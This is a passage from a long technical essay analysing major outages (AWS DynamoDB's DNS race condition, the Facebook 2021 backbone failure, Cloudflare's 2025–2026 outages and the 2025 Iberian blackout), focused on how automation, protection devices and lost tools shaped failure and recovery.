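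Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the failure: the redundant Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transaction and the rollback. All five were meant to make the system more reliable. Using a mathematical model built after the outage, engineers found that later changes had introduced the race condition, so a more careful review of the original design would not have caught it.

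### How the failure reached servers and load balancers

From 11:48 PM, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM. By 1:15 AM they had reconnected some internal services with temporary fixes, and by 2:25 AM they had restored all the records. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes longer, until their resolvers discarded the empty answer they had stored. Howard pointed out that caches, which usually hide short faults, can prolong an outage because resolvers tend to store the absence of a record for longer than they store a record.

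The database had recovered, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, had not. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease, a temporary record that lets it track and control the machine, for every physical server. It renews each lease every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

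At 2:25 AM the manager began to renew the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the manager queued new ones. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It was a metastable failure because it continued after DynamoDB recovered.

A program can be busy and still achieve nothing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the manager handles 100 attempts a minute and each attempt expires after ten minutes. It clears a queue of 500 in five minutes. In a queue of 5,000, the first 1,000 attempts succeed and the other 4,000 expire. If the manager still spends time on the expired attempts, and each one leads to a new attempt at the back of the queue, the new attempts wait at least 40 minutes and expire too. From then on, the manager works at full capacity but renews no leases.

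AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state, and its engineers moved carefully to avoid making things worse. They tried several measures, and at 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager, which emptied their queues. In the invented example, admitting 1,000 attempts at a time would let them all finish. By 5:28 AM the manager held leases on all servers in the region. At Microsoft, restarted servers failed again because accumulated requests were waiting for them, so limiting incoming work probably mattered at Amazon.

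The next backlog formed in Network Manager, the program that sends each new virtual server the settings it needs to communicate. The lease problem had delayed many of these settings updates, and from 6:21 AM they took longer and longer to arrive. Customers could start new servers, but these had no working network connection. Engineers reduced the load on Network Manager, and updates were arriving at normal speed again by 10:36 AM.

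The late network settings also caused false failures in health checks. A separate system checks the nodes of AWS's Network Load Balancer (the machines that forward customers' traffic) and the servers behind them. This system put new virtual servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some checks alternated between failing and succeeding even though the equipment was healthy. The system removed equipment from DNS after each failure and put it back after each success.

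These constant changes overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole availability zones out of service for some load balancers. Applications without enough capacity in their other zones began to lose connections. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers disabled the automatic failover, which returned the healthy equipment to service and, according to AWS, resolved the connection errors. They turned the failover back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

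Automatic replacement caused a similar problem in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, which replaces a machine when its credentials expire. During the outage, credentials expired but no new machines were available, so the replacement jobs got stuck and left customers' databases unusable. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 AM but did not restore the last of these databases until 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB's addresses came back.

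Customers could not open support cases for the first three hours. The support site had moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass its account-data system if that system did not respond. But the system returned invalid data, so the site blocked legitimate users.

### What engineers had to do by hand

The team that restored the DNS records had practised for updates stopping, but its tools relied on the Enactor, which had broken. Engineers therefore repaired some of their internal tools first, which Howard said sped up the rest of the recovery.

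They also had trouble finding the cause. One alarm pointed directly to it, but the team had received hundreds and needed 15 minutes to sort through them. Howard warned against adding an alarm after every incident, because the extra alarms get in the way during a large incident. The records carried long random identifiers, which suit machines but are hard for tired people to compare at three in the morning. Surfing Complexity welcomes Howard's frankness about these difficulties, but notes that his closing lessons did not include making systems easier for responders to diagnose.

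Besides restoring the addresses, engineers mostly intervened by limiting automation. They throttled requests, emptied queues, halted replacement jobs and disabled failover. By 5:38 AM, they had also switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors in every AWS region. They knew by then that there was a race condition, though not exactly how it worked, and it could have occurred in any region at any time. Some regions may have kept running the same flawed automation for nearly six hours after the deletion.

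AWS could switch the system off because DynamoDB can run for days without address changes. AWS plans DynamoDB's capacity weeks or months ahead and does not need to add servers in an emergency. In Northern Virginia, however, someone had to repair an empty record first, because freezing the addresses would have left it empty.

Howard said that engineers had fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October, installed it in a first region by 24 October, and had the automation running again worldwide by 28 October. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, which relied on AWS's earlier summary, still described the repair as a plan. As of July 2026, AWS had listed no later outage among its public post-event summaries. This is weak evidence that the fix works, because AWS commits to publishing a summary only for outages with broad and significant impact, and the last three listed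 were each more than a year apart.

AWS is working on a longer project that would limit the damage from another bug of this kind. It writes a single DNS plan for a whole region, which makes it easier to share capacity between DynamoDB's different names but also lets one bad update disconnect every customer there. It is now dividing the service into cells, a form of bulkhead in which separate copies of DynamoDB each have their own name and DNS management. AWS had already divided other parts of DynamoDB this way by October 2025, but not DNS management. The change will take time because customers have to update their software before they can use the new names.

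### Limits on automatic removal

AWS announced a "velocity control mechanism" for the load balancers. It will limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover between zones. Amazon had made a similar promise about a tool its employees used after an outage in February 2017. An employee had mistyped one input to a command meant to remove a few servers from S3, Amazon's storage service. The command removed many more, and S3 failed for about three hours. According to *5 lessons from Amazon's S3 cloud blunder* (Lee, 2026), Amazon said it would address the tool's ability to remove too much capacity too quickly.

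How much a limit helps depends on how fast people respond. A load balancer with 30 nodes, ten in each of three zones, might need 18 to carry its traffic. False alarms in two zones would remove 20 and overload the other ten. If the load balancer may remove only four nodes at the start of each hour, it still has 18 at the end of the third hour. Amazon's engineers took two hours and 44 minutes from detecting the problem to disabling the failover, so this limit would have given them just enough time.

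The same limit does harm when a zone really fails, because six of the ten broken nodes would stay in service for the first hour. If traffic spread evenly over the 26 nodes still in use, about 23% of connections would fail.

A fixed minimum avoids this drawback. Some load balancers follow a similar rule and stop removing servers once a set share has failed. If the load balancer can remove nodes immediately but must always keep 18, it can drop all ten nodes of a broken zone at once, and false alarms in two zones still leave enough nodes. The minimum works less well if more than 12 nodes break, because the load balancer must then keep using some broken ones. AWS already lets customers set a similar threshold, which it calls "fail open". AWS's short description of the new mechanism would fit either an hourly limit or a minimum, though the word "velocity" suggests an hourly limit.

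Neither kind of limit distinguishes false alarms from real faults, so an engineer still has to do that. AWS's *Zonal shift for your Network Load Balancer* advises customers to check the available capacity before manually moving traffic out of a zone. In October, the automatic failover took zones out of service even when too little capacity remained.

AWS also promised to add tests of the EC2 lease manager's recovery process, which had failed under the volume of work that morning. It also promised better throttling for the systems that distribute network settings. The throttle will limit new work based on the length of the queue, so that engineers do not have to reduce the load by hand.

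### Whether automation was to blame

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) concluded that "automation caused the outage and made it harder to recover". The timeline largely supports this. The clean-up deleted the live addresses, the lease manager overloaded itself with repeated attempts, and the health checks removed working equipment. Constellation Research also reports that AWS is adding manual reviews, but AWS's list of remedies does not include any.

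AWS's case for automation is that its staff could not keep hundreds of thousands of records current by hand as hardware fails and capacity changes. Manual commands can also take down a region's services, as happened in the S3 outage of 2017. Past reliability is another argument for the existing system. InfoQ quotes Roman Siewko, a consultant, who put availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 hours in five, so most of the five-year total probably came from this one outage. The system as a whole rarely failed, but these figures do not measure how much downtime automation prevented or caused.

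The days without DNS automation are a more direct test. Other regions ran on frozen addresses from 20 October until engineers switched the automation back on between 24 and 28 October, and Howard described no harm from this. This shows that most updates could wait, though a few days are too short to show that AWS could do without the automation. AWS looked at why the Planner had produced so many plans and found that most added capacity or shifted bulk traffic, neither of which was urgent. Howard said the race would never have come to light with fewer plans. AWS therefore has good reason to automate its DNS records, but much less reason to update them so often.

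AWS wants to make some changes quickly, such as moving traffic out of an availability zone that is partly failing. Howard considered giving these urgent changes a fast path and sending everything else through a slow one, where engineers could take hours to roll out each change carefully. The drawback is that AWS would rarely use the fast path, so it could not be sure that it worked. With a single path, everyday updates constantly test the mechanism that emergencies depend on, but they also give a hidden race condition more chances to occur. Howard said the choice was not obvious.

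## How Facebook and Cloudflare engineers lost their own tools

Amazon's engineers had to repair some of their own tools before they could restore DynamoDB's addresses. Engineers at Facebook in October 2021 and at Cloudflare in November 2025 were in a worse position, because a fault reached the whole network almost at once and many of the systems they used to find and undo mistakes depended on the network that had failed.

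### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook keeps its users' data in large data centres, and smaller facilities around the world connect the company to the rest of the internet. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest small facility, which sends it to a data centre over the backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router.

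During one of these jobs, a command meant only to assess the available backbone capacity cut every link in the backbone. Facebook (2021) said that a program audits such commands to stop dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The company did not make clear whether an engineer or another program issued the command. Its first statement had mentioned only a faulty configuration change on the backbone routers, according to Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage*. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tool misjudged the command or recognised the danger and failed to block it, and the two faults would need different repairs.

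The small facilities also house Facebook's authoritative DNS servers. Other networks find these servers through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can deliver traffic to. If a DNS server cannot reach the data centres, it withdraws its announcement, and queries go to a DNS server at another site. This health check with failover works well when one site has a bad connection. On 4 October every site lost its connection to the data centres at the same moment, so every DNS server withdrew its announcement, and nobody could reach the servers even though they were still running.

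Each site applied the rule independently. The removal limits that some load balancers use would be hard to apply here, because a site that has lost the backbone cannot easily count the other sites that are left. Facebook could instead have exempted a few sites from the rule so that some DNS servers always stayed reachable. This would have helped users little, because an app that found the right address would still have reached a facility with no route to a data centre. But some internal tools might have kept working.

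Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says that, from outside, it looked as if someone had pulled the cables from Facebook's data centres all at once, and describes the DNS failure as the first symptom of a larger fault. APNIC's *Learning from Facebook’s mistakes* (2021) points out that a brief loss of authoritative servers normally does little harm, because resolvers keep recent answers for a while. This loss lasted about six hours, according to Pixel Envy's *Facebook Releases More Details About the Cause of Yesterday’s Six-Hour Outage*.

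### Why Facebook's engineers could not get in

Engineers normally connect to the data centres over the network that had failed. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the tools they use to investigate outages. Out-of-band access is meant for this situation, but it was down too, and Facebook did not explain why. On the mailing list of NANOG (2021), a group of North American network operators, one engineer asked whether the loss of DNS had broken the out-of-band access as well. If so, separate cables would not have helped, because engineers' computers could not have looked up the addresses of the equipment at the other end. An out-of-band network needs its own names, logins and encryption keys as well as its own cables. Keeping a list of numerical addresses on each engineer's laptop would be a simple precaution against this particular fault.

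Facebook sent engineers to the data centres in person, but it had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even for someone standing next to them. Staff had to activate special access procedures before anyone could work on the equipment, confirm the cause and bring the backbone back. The repair also took longer because engineers could not see the routers' status remotely. A separate read-only connection might have let them diagnose the fault while their colleagues were still travelling.

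Once the backbone was up, the data centres could communicate again, but engineers did not turn all the services back on at once because a sudden surge of traffic could have caused new crashes. Individual data centres had also reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and suddenly reversing such a drop could endanger the electrical systems and the caches. Data Center Knowledge (2016) reported that an entire Facebook data centre drew tens of megawatts at the time, so these drops were large.

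In those drills, which Facebook calls "storms", engineers take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Facebook started them after a real storm on the American east coast made its engineering team wonder what would happen if it lost a data centre. The company credited the drills with giving staff the experience to raise the load gradually in 2021, and services returned without another systemwide failure. But no drill had simulated the loss of the backbone. A drill that leaves the backbone running probably leaves most of the staff's tools running too, so engineers had practised restoring services far more than working without tools.

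### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. It stores copies of pages close to visitors and filters out attacks, so when it fails, people see an error page even if the website is working. One filter, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to have come from a program rather than a person. A configuration file lists the traits of a request, called features, that the model uses. Because bot operators change their methods quickly, Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes with a database query and sent it to every machine in its network (Cloudflare, 2025).

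At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions so that queries would run under each user's own account instead of a shared one. This was meant to keep one bad query from affecting other users. As a side effect, users could now see descriptions of the underlying tables that store the data, as well as of the tables they normally query. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database, so it began to return the same columns more than once and the file doubled in size.

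The core proxy, the program that handles visitors' traffic, reserves memory in advance to save time. It had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so that Cloudflare was using, but the bad file contained more than 200. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, and the post-mortem does not explain the difference.) The proxy checked the limit, but its code did not handle a failure to load the file, so the program crashed and visitors received error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also saw servers that answered but could not process requests.

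Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the proxy at the time. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept carrying traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, websites on the old version with rules to block bots turned away many real visitors. Customers on that version who did not use the scores noticed nothing. The old version did less damage overall, but its failure was harder to spot because it produced no errors.

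### Why staff suspected an attack

Engineers were updating the database gradually, one part of the cluster at a time. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a part with the new permissions, and a good file otherwise. The whole network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again, until the update had reached every part of the cluster and all the files were bad. Releasing the database change in stages made the fault intermittent but did not limit the damage, because each file still went to the whole network at once.

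Faults inside a company's own software rarely disappear without a repair, so the recoveries made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which it hosts outside its own network, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a sign that someone was attacking both the page and the network. The first visible symptom, a slow data store called Workers KV, also misled engineers, who spent time limiting accounts and redirecting traffic to help it.

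An automatic test had detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on Cloudflare's timeline. Most of the delay came from diagnosis, as the team was not confident that the feature file was responsible until 13:37. At 14:24 it stopped the automatic creation of new files. Engineers then placed an older file in the distribution queue by hand and forced the proxy to restart, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare's debugging software had made matters slightly worse, because it gathered extra information about every unexpected error and used so much processor time that it slowed the traffic that still worked.

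The failure spread to other products through their dependencies. Workers KV received its requests through the core proxy, and Access, which checks people's identity before admitting them to a private application, relied on Workers KV. Most new logins through Access therefore failed, while existing sessions continued. Turnstile, which distinguishes people from bots, did not load. Cloudflare uses Turnstile on the login page of its dashboard, where customers change their settings. Customers who were not already logged in and had no access token for Cloudflare's programming interface (API) could not make urgent changes, such as sending visitors around Cloudflare.

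Engineers reduced these problems at about 13:05 by letting Workers KV bypass the proxy. But after the good file arrived, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard from 14:40 until about 15:30, when engineers restored it by adding capacity.

Cloudflare's staff had similar difficulties because the company protects its internal tools with the same security products it sells. *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published in December, acknowledges that these products kept employees from tools they needed to fix the problem, and that some internal systems had failed along with the network. The company did not estimate how much this delayed the repair.

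### Gated software, instant configuration

Cloudflare already had a staged rollout for software. A new version first handles Cloudflare employees' traffic, then that of a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes how the release system decides whether to continue. Each team chooses measurements of its service's health, such as the share of requests that end in an error over ten minutes, and sets a limit, for example 0.1%. If the measurements worsen on the machines running the new version, the system pauses the release or restores the old version, sometimes before anyone knows which service has broken. Engineers replay data from past incidents to check how quickly the system would have reacted.

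Configuration changes did not go through these gates. A separate system, Quicksilver, delivered a new setting to 90% of servers within seconds. This speed helps customers block attackers, and Cloudflare's staff used the same system for their own settings. The company later concluded that this speed is often useful but rarely necessary. A bad value can crash a program just as new code can, as happened with the November file, although engineers tend to see configuration as safer than software because it changes only the values that a program reads.

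Staged rollout delays updates to a filter that must react quickly. If a feature file has to pass through four ten-minute stages, it is 40 minutes old when it reaches the last machines, and the database has produced eight newer files by then. One-minute stages would still catch a crash, but they might miss a slower fault. The choice of measurement also matters. An error rate would have exposed the crashes in the new proxy immediately, but engineers would have had to monitor the scores themselves to notice the zero scores in the old one.

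Cloudflare's network failed again on 5 December, before the company had extended staged rollout to configuration changes. Engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular framework for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory for inspection, and the engineers were gradually raising that amount from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a "killswitch", a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. This second change reached the whole network within seconds.

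Nobody had used the killswitch on this type of rule before. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the rule's result, which did not exist, and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years. Engineers had released this change instantly, thinking it could not affect customers, although they had staged another change that they knew would. For about 25 minutes, the errors affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

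Cloudflare said the new proxy avoided this bug because it is written in Rust, a programming language with stricter checks. But the new proxy was the one that crashed in November, so engineers using a stricter language still have to decide what the program should do with bad input.

### What Cloudflare had completed by late 2026

Under its Code Orange plan, Cloudflare put three kinds of work ahead of everything else: staged rollout of configuration, defined behaviour when something goes wrong, and emergency access without circular dependencies. It aimed to finish by the end of March 2026 and reported on 1 May that the work was complete.

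For configuration changes, Cloudflare built Snapstone, which bundles a change into a package, releases it in stages, monitors the results and reverses the change if they worsen. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. Cloudflare says that internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", so some exceptions remain. It has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and to update the copy for free customers first. In early 2026 it was still extending this arrangement to more systems.

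Cloudflare's programs now keep using the last good configuration when they receive one they cannot read, which the company calls failing stale. If a program has no good configuration, engineers have decided beforehand whether it should fail open, letting traffic through without the missing function, or fail closed, stopping the traffic. Failing open is better for a bot filter, because a few unwanted bots do less harm than an outage, but a login check that failed open would admit anyone. Cloudflare also wrote coding rules and uses AI reviewers to flag code that breaks them. One rule bans, in almost all of the company's code, the instruction that crashed the proxy in November.

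Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages of 2025. The claim is credible for the November outage, because keeping the previous file would have prevented it even if the staged rollout had missed the fault. But this is the company's own judgement, made after it understood the failures.

An outage on 20 February 2026 showed that the repairs could introduce new faults. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that some customers bring their own internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces blocks of these, called prefixes, on their behalf. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when a customer asked. As part of Code Orange, engineers replaced this risky step with an automatic clean-up task. The task queried a database for the prefixes awaiting deletion but left that filter blank. The server ignored the blank filter and returned every customer's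 prefixes, and the task began to delete them all. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out the irony that the change was part of a programme to improve reliability.

The task withdrew prefixes gradually, and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that pace it would have withdrawn the rest in less than two and a half more hours. The software release that contained the task had finished ten minutes before the task first ran, so health measurements taken during the release could not have revealed the fault. Earlier tests had covered the steps a customer would take, but not a program that deleted data without a customer's request.

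Many customers could announce their prefixes again from the dashboard, but about 300 prefixes had also lost their settings, and engineers had to restore those by hand. Laravel (2026), a company that hosts web applications, tried the dashboard at about 19:40 UTC but found the option locked. It had to wait for Cloudflare and was fully back at 21:57. The last prefixes returned at 23:03, just over five hours after the first withdrawals (Cloudflare's stated total of six hours and seven minutes does not match its timeline). Cloudflare was building a system to restore an earlier state quickly, but it was not yet in use. Tuber and Trumic also promised a circuit breaker that would automatically stop changes that are too fast or too broad, which would have suited this fault well. Cloudflare did not mention the circuit breaker in its completion report.

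There is little public evidence of how the new arrangements have performed since. The completion report was the newest entry in an August 2026 copy of Cloudflare's list of post-mortems, but the list left out the February outage, so other incidents may be missing too. On 20 November the dashboard and API failed in Europe for 29 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 20, 2026* (2026). Six days later Cloudflare (2026) reported more dashboard and API errors, while stored pages and security features at the edge of its network continued to work. APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026) puts the length of that incident at two hours and 13 minutes. The notices do not give a cause for either incident. Websites stayed up this time, but some customers again had trouble changing their settings.

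### Emergency access and attackers

Before Code Orange, only a handful of Cloudflare's employees could use its "break glass" procedures, which grant extra privileges in an emergency, and the procedures gave access to few tools. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April 2026. Regular practice addresses the concern Amazon's engineers had about a fast path they would rarely use.

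Each backup route also gives attackers another way in, and the risk grows with the number of people who can use it. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance each year of stealing any one employee's emergency credentials. With five holders, the chance of at least one theft is about 0.5%. With 200 holders, it is about 18%. If every emergency action needs two people's approval, the attacker has to steal two sets of credentials, and the chance with 200 holders falls to just under 2%. The calculation assumes thefts are independent, so it understates the danger from an attacker who breaks into the system that stores all the credentials. Cloudflare has not published how many people can use its new routes or how many must approve an action.

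Facebook considered the same trade-off and concluded that much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event, although it gave no figures for either. This is reasonable for locked buildings and hardened routers, which probably stop intruders far more often than they delay a repair. But it does not justify the failure of the out-of-band network, because Facebook gave no sign that security measures had disabled it, and having a backup fail together with the main network does not improve security.

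Companies can reduce the conflict by separating emergency access that only shows the state of the equipment from access that can reconfigure it. Engineers at both companies spent much of their outage without a diagnosis, and view-only access is much less useful to a thief. Companies could give it to more people while still requiring two approvals or a site visit for changes.

Neither company could safely relax its checks just because an outage had begun, since an attacker could cause an outage to make staff open the emergency route. On 18 November, Cloudflare's engineers did not know at first whether they were facing an attack or their own mistake. The emergency route therefore needs its own identity checks, strong enough to withstand an intruder who is already active. They must also run on systems that do not depend on the failed network.

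## How protection devices acted before grid operators could in Spain and Virginia

Spain's grid operators had working control rooms on 28 April 2025 but almost no time to act, whereas engineers at Facebook and Cloudflare had hours but could not reach many of their tools. Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid 22 seconds after the first large automatic disconnection, and both countries lost power seconds later. In Northern Virginia in July 2024, data centres' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand from the grid, most of it within 16 seconds of a fault on a power line. In both places, devices that companies had installed to protect their own equipment disturbed the shared grid.

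### Voltage, frequency and protection relays

All generators and consumers on one grid share a frequency, 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency falls when consumers use more power than generators supply and rises when they use less, so automatic controllers keep adjusting the generators' output. Voltage differs from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. It is measured in MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Generators can do either, and operators can also switch on capacitors, which supply reactive power, or shunt reactors, large coils that absorb it. A long high-voltage line supplies reactive power when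 lightly loaded and absorbs it when heavily loaded.

Excessive voltage can damage insulation, and low voltage can crash computers, so owners of power plants and large users of electricity install protection relays. A relay measures the voltage and trips, meaning it opens a switch, if the voltage stays beyond a set threshold for longer than a set delay. The relay protects the equipment behind it regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid, so grid rules limit how early it may act. The duty to stay connected during a disturbance of a given size and length is called ride-through.

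### Spain, 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, in March 2026. According to the final report, this was Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power.

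About half an hour earlier, at 12:03, power, voltage and frequency in Spain and Portugal started to swing about 0.63 times a second, and did so for five minutes. From 12:19 to 12:22, the Iberian grid swung against the rest of the continent about once every five seconds. Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol, which ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes. They switched on extra lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant flow.

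These measures stopped the swings, but they also left Spain's lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. When the voltage had been low during the swings, operators had switched off some shunt reactors to raise it. By 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff operated the reactors by hand and needed time to decide on and make each change.

At that moment, the voltage on the main network, nominally 400 kilovolts (kV), was below 420 kV, and nothing looked urgent. The voltage then rose quickly.

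| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rises | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
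| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with Europe | |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:24 | The links to Morocco and France disconnect, and the grid collapses | |

Investigators put the loss by 12:33:18 at more than 2.5 gigawatts (GW). They exclude the 500 MW reduction but count the 317 MW rise in net demand as lost generation. The panel attributes part of that rise to rooftop solar systems that disconnected because of high voltage, so the buildings drew more from the grid. Operators could neither see nor control most of these systems. Digital Substation puts the demand that eventually went unserved at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, so the 2.5 GW was about 8% of the total.

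Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the Granada trip. The plants near Badajoz tripped 19 seconds later, and the two countries began to lose synchronism about three seconds after that. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Drawing on the panel's findings, *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage on that timescale.

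From 12:33:19, automatic load shedding cut off customers as the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But it also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel found that load shedding had worked as the rules required but could not stop a cascade driven by overvoltage.

Portugal restored its whole grid by 00:22 the next morning, and Spain by about 04:00. Phone connections at local network companies and power plants failed during the restoration and slowed it. The panel recommended that grid operators and important power plants have communications that last at least 24 hours and do not depend on public networks, a form of out-of-band access.

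### How one trip led to the next

Many of the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the active power they produced. A plant producing P megawatts at power factor f absorbs P × tan(arccos f) MVAr, or about 0.2 MVAr per megawatt at a power factor of 0.98. When such plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 MVAr less, which pushed the already rising voltage higher.

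A plant that trips stops absorbing reactive power altogether. The plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 MVAr just before it tripped, so this one trip removed more absorption than the 500 MW reduction had. The voltage then rose at other plants, which brought their relays closer to tripping. The surviving plants in Spain faced higher voltage rather than the extra work that surviving machines had to handle in the cascading overloads at AT&T and Microsoft.

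A hypothetical example shows how one relay's setting can determine whether five plants stay connected. The plants have relays that trip at 436, 438, 440, 442 and 444 kV, and each plant lowers the voltage by 2 kV by absorbing reactive power. The voltage is 434 kV when a disturbance adds 2 kV. The first plant trips at 436 kV, and its loss raises the voltage to 438 kV, which trips the next plant. All five trip in turn, and the voltage ends at 446 kV. If the first plant's owner had set its relay to 437 kV, the voltage would have stopped at 436 kV and no plant would have tripped. In a real grid, the effect of a trip weakens with distance and relays have different delays, so the sequence is much harder to predict.

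### Disputes over responsibility

The panel had no mandate to assign liability. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, said there was "no single cause", according to Euronews (2026). The blackout had raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, but the government and some experts rejected the criticism.

The panel found in simulations that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with significantly higher inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide and solar panels do not. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes this finding, which contradicts some commentators who blamed a lack of inertia. Extra spinning generators could still have helped by absorbing reactive power, so the finding does not settle how many conventional plants a grid needs.

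How renewable plants controlled their reactive power mattered, but Spanish rules required them to use a fixed power factor. Most could have responded to the voltage instead. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, noted that Spain had for many years required plants to have this capability without using it. The panel counted the lack of any response to voltage among the root causes, but plant owners can fairly say they followed the rules, so the criticism applies mostly to the rules and those who kept them in place.

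Conventional power plants, by contrast, had to follow a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several large ones did not. The rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond, and plants faced no economic consequence for falling short. A plant could also have met the 75% requirement but missed its reference value during a critical minute. The panel said some plants might have had exemptions.

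Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, decides which conventional plants must run to support voltage. On the evening of 27 April, the owner of a unit in Andalusia scheduled to run all the next day declared it unavailable. Another unit replaced it overnight. On the morning of the 28th, after security assessments, Red Eléctrica decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade, so this decision looks damaging in hindsight. The simulations do not establish that one more unit would have been enough, especially since units that were running did not always absorb as much reactive power as they should have.

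Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that a series of circumstances had gone far beyond the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. The grid had lost more than one component by 12:33. However, the rule works best when failures are independent, and relays that react to the same high voltage do not trip independently. Counting their trips separately therefore makes the event look less likely than it was.

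The other main dispute is about plants that tripped too early. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, a Spanish government committee reported "apparently improper" disconnections and a lack of voltage control capacity. It also ruled out a cyberattack. Red Eléctrica (2025) called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent more "incorrect" disconnections. The panel agreed that many settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the system's needs. Some relays had thresholds below the required limits, and some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief peak pass.

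Plant owners had little room for error, though. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a plant could follow its rules and still disconnect at a voltage the operator was allowed to reach.

The relay and the control room also measured different voltages. When the Granada transformer tripped, its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, well within limits. The relay that tripped it was on the 220 kV side, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. A transformer's settings determine how the two voltages relate, so one side can be too high while the other looks normal. According to pv magazine, the panel never found the cause of some later trips because data was missing. This makes it hard to say how much of the cascade came from wrong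 settings and how much from correct settings with too little margin.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

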